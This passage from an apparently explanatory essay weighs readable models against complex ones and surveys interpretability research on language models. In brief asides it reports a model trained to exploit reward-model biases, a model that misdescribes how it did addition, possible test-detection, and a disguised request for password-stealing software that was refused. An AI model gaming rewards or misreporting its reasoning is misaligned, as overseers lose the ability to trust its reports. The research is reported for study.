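where ε is a small margin that the researcher chooses. Rudin suggests measuring the best error with boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If the best model is wrong 33 per cent of the time and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34 per cent of the time.

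Limited data also makes models hard to tell apart. Each test set in the CORELS experiment had 692 people, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The half-point difference between COMPAS and the rules is well within that.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. For this to hold, many models must fit the data almost equally well, and their predictions must differ enough that a simple function can come close to at least one of them. The variables must also mean something to people, since a short formula of meaningless variables isn't readable. Rudin gives this as a reason to expect simple models in many fields but doesn't claim that every dataset has one. One sign that the conditions hold is that very different methods perform about equally well, as they did in Broward County.

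Finding a simple model can also be harder than training a complex one. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but only because its designers had proved that it could skip most possible lists. On another dataset, about police searches in New York, CORELS took less than a second when λ, the penalty for each extra rule, was 0.04 and about 27 minutes when it was 0.0025, because a lower penalty leaves many more lists to consider. One doctor who worked with Rudin spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Many organisations have nobody trained to do this work.

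A large Rashomon set also means that equally accurate models can treat the same person differently, as CORELS's two lists do:

| Person | List with age, sex and prior offences | List with age and prior offences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 19, no prior offences | New charge | No new charge |
| Woman, 19, no prior offences | No new charge | No new charge |
| Man, 22, two prior offences | New charge | New charge |
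| Woman, 24, three prior offences | No new charge | New charge |
| Man, 40, four prior offences | New charge | New charge |

Rudin welcomes this freedom because experts can choose whichever accurate model makes most sense to them. The 19-year-old man may not, since he has no record and whether a court considers him a risk depends on a choice that accuracy can't settle. But with readable lists he can at least see the choice and object to it. Readable lists also help people see a likely reason for racial disparities. Both COMPAS and the CORELS lists wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, and black defendants in the data tend to be younger and to have longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes against 2.6 for white defendants.

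### What people understand

Readable models are useful to the public only if people understand them. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how accurate models were and whether people understood them, using two public-policy problems. One was predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was predicting which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least 645,000 dollars, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The researchers assumed there was enough money to tutor or inspect only a quarter of the cases.

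| Measure | Best complex model | Best readable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students: correct among those picked for tutoring | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: correct among those picked for inspection | 85% | 78% |

The last row shows a real advantage for complexity. Out of every 1,000 houses the model picked as expensive, about 70 more would be correct. But of the three complex models, only XGBoost, a type of boosted trees, had this advantage. It also found only slightly more of the expensive houses, 77 per cent against 74.

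To study understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each saw one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one complex model, with or without a chart of Shapley values. They had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the model's most important feature.

Overall, people did about as well with the complex models as with the readable ones, and they rated the readable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the feature at the top was the most important, although the instructions gave the correct ranking. The linear formula helped people identify the most important feature but didn't help them predict an output.

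Bell and colleagues conclude that a complex model may be both the most accurate and the easiest to explain, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Participants saw a random forest as the complex model, and it did no better on the selected cases than the best readable model in the survey. XGBoost did better but wasn't in the survey. All participants also received a summary of how important each feature was, so the study compared a short summary with the same summary plus a formula, a tree or a chart. It found that people with about ten minutes often got little from the extra detail.

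That is a useful warning for anyone who plans to print a formula in a refusal letter. It doesn't show that a formula is useless to an applicant with a reason to study it, or to an auditor who checks it for the applicant. Neither task required participants to find a mistake, which is where a readable model should help most.

The housing data also show how a readable model can have obscure variables. In early versions, postal codes were always the most important features. A formula that adds points for a postal code is easy to calculate, but it explains little to someone who doesn't know the area. The researchers removed postal codes for this reason and because they are closely linked to race in the United States.

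### Where the trade-off stands for tabular data

Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, accept Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but warn that readable models may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather openly accept any loss of accuracy than rely on what they call "the fool's gold of explainable AI/ML".

Choosing a readable model sacrificed little performance in a recent medical comparison. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a modern kind of generalised additive model, against nine alternatives. On data from 88,413 people, it scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8430 for XGBoost, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for TabICL. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the readable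 model was within that margin of every alternative.

The paper's title refers to target leakage, which occurs when an input gives away the answer. This can make a model look much better than it is. Bell and colleagues found a mild case in their student data, where the number of absences included those from the year they were trying to predict.

TabICL is a newer kind of model, trained in advance on many different tables. An engineer gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. This is convenient but can be slow. TabICL took about 19 minutes to score the 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

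These pretrained models are the most serious challenge to Rudin's claim about tabular data. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result from the TabArena benchmark, in which one of them, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed carefully tuned tree-based models across a broad range of datasets. The cardiovascular study used an older version, TabPFN v2. *TabReliBench* (2026) cites even newer models, including TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM, both from September 2026.

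However, TabArena's result is an aggregate rank, and a model can rank first by winning many comparisons narrowly. The rank doesn't show how many more defaults a lender would predict correctly with that model. The available evidence suggests that a good readable model often comes within about a percentage point of the best complex one, but not reliably enough to assume so for a new problem. The lender can find out by building both. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

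If the simpler model is less accurate, somebody has to decide whether the loss matters. In an experiment for *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), about 80 per cent of participants would accept a relative loss of accuracy of up to 4 per cent in exchange for a readable rule. Another fifth refused at 5 per cent, but at least 30 per cent would still choose the rule at a loss of 25 per cent. Most participants were computer science or business students with nothing at stake. The English juries are a better guide to how much the acceptable loss depends on the decision, because they refused almost any loss of accuracy in medicine but accepted a large one in criminal justice.

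Pretrained models may also help engineers build readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a pretrained network takes a table as input and produces the graphs of an additive model. The simpler additive model makes the predictions, so a lender could check every graph without knowing how the complex network produced it.

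### Images and text

The argument for simple models is much weaker when the input is an image. A single pixel means nothing, so a short rule about a few pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin concedes that neural networks have major advantages on images and proposes making part of the network readable instead.

Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds. During training it picks out typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these examples and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The comparisons are a faithful explanation of the choice because the network uses them to make it. Such networks have been roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. They are easier to understand but still complex, because a deep network calculates how similar two heads are and nobody can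 follow that step by hand.

For general text, no small readable model comes close to a large language model. The simplest candidate would be a table showing how often each token follows each other token. With Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, that table would have 25.6 billion entries, yet its prediction for the next word after "The bank refused the" would be based only on "the". A table that used the last two tokens would still leave out "bank", and it would have about 4,100 trillion entries, well over a thousand times as many as Kimi K3 has parameters.

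A narrow decision based on text is different, because people can often turn the text into named variables first. The New York electricity project did this with engineers' written reports of faults, and its best models were still simple. A lender could do the same with applicants' letters, using a language model to extract a few facts from each letter and putting them into a formula that the applicant can check. The applicant could then correct a wrong fact, even though the language model that extracted it remained unreadable.

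## How much of a large language model can be explained?

No small, readable model can replace a large language model on general text, so any explanation of the large model's output has to come from the large model itself. An engineer with the parameters can record every number the model computes, but there are too many to read, and the units in which the model computes may not match any concept a person has.

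Much of the computation happens in neurons, the small units that do the second job in each layer. A neuron turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and

what the neuron adds to the token's list = its activation × a fixed list of numbers

If every neuron stood for one concept, such as Texas or the French language, reading the record of their activity would be slow but straightforward, and software could do most of it. But researchers kept finding neurons, which they call polysemantic, that were active on inputs with nothing obvious in common. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, an engineer can learn very little from a list of the most active neurons.

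### A more readable replacement

In March 2025 Anthropic tried to get around the second difficulty by building a stand-in for the model out of more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one token.

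The researchers first trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons in each layer add to the list. Its units are called features, and the version for Haiku has 30 million of them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty has the same purpose as the one CORELS puts on extra rules. It keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one token. In Haiku, an average of 235 are active per token. The researchers then label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

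The copy is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent for Haiku. When the researchers ran a replacement on its own in place of a smaller, 18-layer model, it chose the same next token half the time. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which are harder to match than average. To make up for these errors, they add them back in for each prompt as unlabelled nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones. The output then matches exactly, but the graph contains causes that nobody can interpret.

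With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times the weight of its link to the later feature, which becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a link of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature would contribute 2. For one prompt, the network is then something like the lender's table of points, except that even a short prompt can produce millions of links.

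A program therefore removes the nodes and links that least influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links may remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram of the groups.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also has direct links from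 Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas is only part of the cause.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Addition is the example that the researchers could check most thoroughly. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95 without writing out any steps. The graph has two main paths, plus one of intermediate precision:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in the question | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
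| Combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Property of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Of the numbers that end in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95. Neither path is enough to give the answer by itself.

The middle row may look unnecessary, since a network could surely go straight from the two numbers to a property of their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show why it can't. A feature responds to a weighted total of its inputs. Write T(1, 4) for the total that a feature receives when the question is 1 + 4. Then

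T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature that directly detected "the sum is 5" would need both totals on the left to pass its threshold. At least one on the right would then pass it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So the model needs an intermediate step with features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9. In effect it has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have.

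The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough-size path largely intact. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" would give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates the two paths but doesn't predict every digit.

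The feature for 6 plus 9 also helped Haiku predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It helped because the year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An explanation that starts from one sum can therefore cover outputs that seem unrelated to it.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method in the schoolbooks it learned from, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph shows that it used a different method.

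### What the graphs miss

Addition suits this method unusually well because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Earlier, they had labelled some features from ordinary text and made numerous mistakes, such as thinking the 6-plus-9 feature detected any sum ending in 5. For a feature that seems to concern politeness or danger, there is no complete set of cases to check the label against.

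Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this is hard to quantify, and "satisfying" is their own standard. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, puts the labour at a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

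Copying the attention patterns causes the most serious gap. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for prompts like this, where the important computation happens in attention.

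Unlabelled errors can also hide the whole explanation. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software even though somebody had disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which may matter. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about somebody, part of the cause may be that these features were inactive.

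Another problem is that the replacement may reach the right output by a different route from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one type of replacement produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, while the type used for Haiku collapsed them into the first layer. The shorter version is much easier to read, but if the real model goes back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, as a third pattern in the longer graph suggested, the shorter version hides this. To measure the problem more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement and in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers.

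According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can therefore test it without relying on Anthropic, but versions that follow the original design still have its gaps.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. Ideally, a short explanation of an output would name a small circuit that is enough to produce it, and engineers would like a program that finds one automatically. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that many versions of this task cannot be solved efficiently if a standard assumption in computer science holds.

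"Hard" here refers to how fast the computing time grows with the size of the network, not to how difficult the circuit is to understand. The simplest method is to try every subset of neurons. At a billion subsets a second, this would take about 37 years for a network of 60 neurons and about 40 trillion years for one of 100. An efficient method takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square. A task is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other notoriously difficult problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

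Small changes in the question make a large difference:

| Question about a network | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Which neurons are active on all of these inputs and none of those? | Efficient method exists |
| Which circuit gives the same output on this input and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Efficient method exists |
| Is there such a circuit of at most a given size, for this input? | NP-complete |
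| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many circuits of at most a given size work for this input? | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems for which a proposed answer is quick to check. An engineer can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it. There is no such quick check that a circuit works for every possible input, which is roughly why the fourth question is harder than the third. This difference also explains why a circuit often reproduces the model's behaviour on the test examples and then fails on others.

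The second question is easy to answer. Suppose the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. If we remove the neurons one by one, in any order, at some point removing a neuron must break the output. An engineer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit left just before that point may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing, so this method doesn't guarantee a short explanation, which is what a reader needs most.

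These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every possible network, but training produces only some of those networks. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that engineers can translate the search for a circuit on one input into satisfiability, another NP-complete problem. Programs for satisfiability work well on many practical cases. An engineer may also be content with a fairly small circuit, or with one that answers a narrower question. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not paralyse research.

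Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit remains hard in the worst case, even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. Trained networks might happen to have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they thought the experiments up to then suggested otherwise. Their proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that language models contain in every layer, so adding attention is unlikely to make the general problem easier.

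### Explanation as compression

Even if a program found the smallest circuit, that circuit might be too large for a person to take in. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argued more generally in *Is Explainable AI a Race Against Model Complexity?* (2022) that an explanation has to leave things out, since a complete one would be as large as the model itself. Explanations have to leave out more as models grow, because what a person can absorb stays about the same. Sarkar doubted that people could expect an explanation for every prediction of a brain-sized model, but he thought this was less of a problem than it seems, partly because a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong.

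Attribution graphs allow a rough measurement of the loss. For one prompt, which involved completing an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph to four different sizes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from readable features that are still in the graph, with 1 meaning all of it:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
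| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes causes a loss of 0.04, and removing 28 of the remaining 55 causes a further loss of 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The 27 nodes left make a diagram that is about as much as anyone would want to read, and it covers only one token of one short prompt.

Sarkar's argument is nearly unanswerable for a whole model, because no page of text can record what 2.8 trillion parameters do. It is weaker for particular questions about a model, because how much an explanation leaves out depends on the model's regularity as well as its size. A table of 10,000 sums is longer than a table of 100 but no harder to explain, since the same rule produces both. Larger models may also be more regular in some respects. Anthropic found that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model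 did. For "the opposite of small", the researchers found largely the same path in English, French and Chinese, with a separate part that selects the language. One explanation of that path therefore applies to all three languages, whereas a model that handled each language separately would need three explanations.

Regularities of this kind make some things easier to explain, but a complete description of the mechanism would still be long. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the massive complexity behind the model's responses, even to simple prompts.

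### Neurons may be more readable than they looked

All this assumes that neurons are unreadable and that researchers need a replacement with better units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had earlier studied individual neurons at OpenAI, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that this assumption is mistaken.

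Much of the field's pessimism came from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. Its most famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that the two share. Researchers had also found almost no neurons they could easily interpret in the network's last layer, which Cammarata blames on faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Later improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the interpretability was a side effect.

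Language models are the harder case. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative, and Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function. Two of Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire and their co-authors then published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they will be active.

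Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers on an Anthropic fellowship, found a reason why neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. Earlier work mostly asked what makes a neuron active, while their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at how the neuron affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, contributes both when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. The two topics look unrelated if one considers only the neuron's inputs, and an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention John.

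Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't include cases where a neuron adds one concept in a chemistry text and an unrelated one in a recipe. An engineer would need to know the context to interpret such a neuron. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the network.

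The older evidence against neurons had some merit. Ameisen and colleagues had compared their replacement with the raw neurons, ignoring weak activations, and the replacement did better on every measure. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, an older and more common kind of replacement, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. This avoids reconstruction errors, so a graph of the real model may be preferable even if it is slightly less tidy than a graph of a replacement.

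*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of the best models' inner workings that anybody understands at under 0.01 per cent. Cammarata's 90 per cent counts neurons with a main job that a person can name, while Hilton's figure concerns how much of the computation anybody understands, so both could be roughly right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished architectures.

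### Do readable parts add up to an explanation?

The best evidence that a few neurons account for most of a model's performance comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that, like Kimi K3, selects a few blocks of parameters (experts) for each token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. They did not change the one expert that always runs. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent.

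The figure of 320 neurons is for one layer. With 320 in each layer, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons on every token. Even if each had a perfect one-line description, an engineer reading one every five seconds would need nearly 18 hours to get through the descriptions for a single token. The descriptions also would not show which neurons mattered for the output or how they combined.

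Models get harder to explain as they grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which fits Goodfire's picture. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Sarkar predicted this kind of trend, though the number grew more slowly than the models themselves, since the largest Gemma 3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

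Facts are spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so an engineer can interpret them individually. But no single neuron accounts for the answer, so a faithful explanation would have to list many small contributions.

Readable neurons can be useful before anyone has worked out how they connect or fully explained the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and helped an auditor find behaviours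 that researchers had hidden in a model.

### Training a model to be readable

Cammarata's image network became readable by accident, but OpenAI has tried to make language models readable on purpose. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at the company published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary model can receive input from every number in a token's list, but in a sparse model it receives input from only a few, so an engineer has far fewer connections to follow.

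One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in an early layer process the opening mark. One detects that there is a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position.
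3. The model predicts a closing mark of the matching kind.

A person can follow the whole circuit. It is a circuit in the strict sense because the researchers tested it with everything else disabled. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the project, explains that they replaced each number outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, and that half a dozen neurons and attention channels were enough for behaviours of this sort. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity in an ordinary model, has more than 1,500 attention channels (over two dozen heads with 64 channels each) and leaves the neurons unexplained.

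So the way engineers train ordinary models, rather than the task, is part of what makes them unreadable. But sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. Closing a quotation is also one of the simplest things a language model does, and nobody has shown that a sparse model's way of writing an essay would fit on a page.

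### One output, one behaviour, a whole model

Engineers can sometimes partly explain the mechanism behind a single output and test that explanation. But an attribution graph explains only one token. At two hours per graph, a 300-token reply would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, so the researchers look for the token on which the rest depends. They did this with the version of Haiku they had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. When asked for a one-line poem, it often added a second poem about having written the first. The researchers traced only the word "And", which began the addition. The graph led back to features for reward-model biases, and suppressing these features reduced the probability of the unwanted poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. This explains well why the addition started, but leaves most of its words unexplained.

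Explaining a behaviour means finding a mechanism that holds across many inputs, and an explanation that fits one case may not fit a similar one. When asked about law schools, the same model tended to end by telling people to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppressing the bias features almost eliminated both. The model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias features contributed to this too, but the stronger paths ran straight from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate". Training had apparently built a separate habit for recipes, which an engineer who studied only the law-school answers would have missed.

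Arithmetic is the behaviour that researchers understand best. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues mapped the connections among 2,931 features that matter for two-digit addition, and could make sense of most of them. For example, features for "the sum ends in 5" receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8, as they should. The map covers every two-digit addition, not just 36 + 59, but making it required a task with only 10,000 possible questions and one right answer to each.

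No one can explain a whole large language model in this sense. The method that worked for addition fails on the full set of features because features that are never active together can still have strong calculated connections, which obscure the ones that matter. Ameisen and colleagues could filter out many of these by checking which features are active at the same time, but that also hides cases where one feature regularly keeps another inactive.

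Anthropic's interpretability team had long made a full account of a model's mechanisms its main goal, but it announced a change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause. Lindsey's reasons include real incidents that need investigating now, and an investigator can often answer the question at hand with much less than a map of the whole model.

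## When is complexity used to avoid explaining?

People usually ask an organisation why it uses a model, how often the model is wrong, or what data went into it, and "it's too complex" answers none of these questions. They seldom ask it to account for every parameter. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks complexity is never a full excuse. He argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that a person or organisation chose to use the system and had reasons for doing so.

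### Somebody decided to use it

The argument goes like this:

1. People build or buy a computer system for a purpose.
2. Before they use it, they decide that it is good enough for that purpose.
3. They have reasons for this decision, such as test results, and can state them.
4. So somebody can always account for the system, even if nobody can follow its arithmetic.
5. If the people it affects can't get that account, the obstacle is the power of whoever controls the system.

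Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network trained on bank statements. Nobody there can say what the network does with a particular number in its middle layers. But the lender can say that it wanted fewer defaults, that the network predicted them better than the formula in a trial, which past loans the trial used, and who approved the change. Kroll wants organisations to record all this, along with the alternatives they rejected and why, and to keep measuring the results once the system is running.

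Kroll's own example is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could soon learn to dress well to get a loan. Kroll says that a proper review should reject such a model. That is right, but a reviewer has to suspect clothing before testing for it, and a network with thousands of inputs has many other possible problems to test for. Kroll accepts that some systems are hard to analyse, but says that designers should build them to allow analysis.

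The third step of Kroll's argument is weaker than it looks. An organisation always has some reason for using a system, but it may be a bad one, such as that a salesperson said the system worked. Even a bad reason is useful to a court or a journalist, though, because it shows that nobody checked whether the system worked.

When a system causes harm and its owners call it inscrutable, Kroll would describe their use of "inadequate technology" as malpractice. Kroll would also apply the term to failing to make a system's results reproducible when they should be. A mistake alone doesn't count, since malpractice requires that more responsible behaviour could have avoided the harm. Kroll calls the question of how much responsibility is enough almost entirely unexplored, so there isn't yet a test that a court could apply.

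A refused applicant can't learn from any of this why they scored 28. Kroll doubts that explaining single decisions does much good, partly because a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong output as easily as to a right one, and people tend to trust machines. A right to individual explanations would also fail to reveal unfairness that appears only across whole groups. These are good reasons not to rely on individual explanations alone. But a letter that mentions a missed payment can expose a mistaken record, which overall test results won't. Kroll cites American and European laws that let people review and correct their data, so the disagreement is mainly about how much giving people a reason adds to those rights.

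### A model with no single purpose

Kroll wrote in 2018 about systems that score credit, choose advertisements or assess defendants. A large language model can write a poem, fix a program or advise on a rash, and its developer can't list everything people will use it for. This makes the first two steps of the argument harder to defend.

The second step is partly right. A developer that releases a model has judged it fit for release and must have had reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 leading companies. Twelve published tests of what their main model could do, but only four had tested its risks before release and published the results when it came out. So most of these companies gave only the part of their reasons that helps to sell the model.

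Testing also becomes weaker evidence when the range of uses is open. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, since

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, it could still fail 10,000 times in ten million conversations. The calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of what people will ask. A lender can approximate this by testing on past applications, but nobody can randomly sample future uses that no one has thought of. A model that detects when it is being tested may also behave differently in ordinary use.

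The argument mostly applies again when a company uses a language model for one particular purpose, because the company can test how well the model serves that purpose. A bank that uses one to extract facts from applicants' letters could have staff extract the facts from 500 of the same letters and count the differences. The bank can't excuse itself by saying that the developer doesn't understand the model either. It does need the developer to tell it some things, such as whether the test material was already in the training data.

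The hardest case is someone asking a general chatbot about a rash. The developer judged the product fit for release but may never have judged whether it was fit to answer this question, and the user cannot judge that. Kroll could reply that the developer knew people would ask medical questions and chose to let the model answer them. That seems right for common uses, because a company can see from its records what people ask. For rare uses, the developer can give its general reasons for releasing the model but must admit that it has none specific to that use.

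### What an operator gains from secrecy

Kroll attributes opacity to power but says less about why people with power would withhold information. Some legal scholars explain this with the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf, has their own interests, and is hard to monitor. A public agency acts for the public by definition. On this view, private lenders, employers and landlords partly do too, because the law forbids them to discriminate or decide arbitrarily, and the public can't see whether they comply.

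Such an operator may build or buy a poor model, because most of the harm falls on the people the model wrongly refuses. It may then resist disclosure, which would expose the model's flaws. Automation doesn't remove the temptation to do either, since people still choose the data and what the model is trained to predict. Amazon once used its own hiring records to train a program to screen job applications, and the program learned to mark women down. That single choice of training data carried over the bias from many separate hiring decisions.

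The scholars make three points about technical opacity:

- The operator chooses the model, and so chooses how opaque it is.
- A readable model often performs nearly as well.
- Even when nobody can explain the model's workings, the operator can disclose other useful things, such as its goal, its data and its errors.

The first two points hold for the lender's tabular data but mostly fail for general text. The third holds everywhere, because an operator can count a model's mistakes without understanding its parameters. It is therefore the one to raise with a company that says its model is too complex to explain.

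### Errors as a reason to ask for more

The same scholars propose that operators of important systems should always publish how their decisions are distributed across social groups and how often each kind of mistake occurs. If this information showed suspicious patterns, the operator would have to justify itself or disclose more.

In an invented example, a lender's neural network assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group would repay a loan.

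| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
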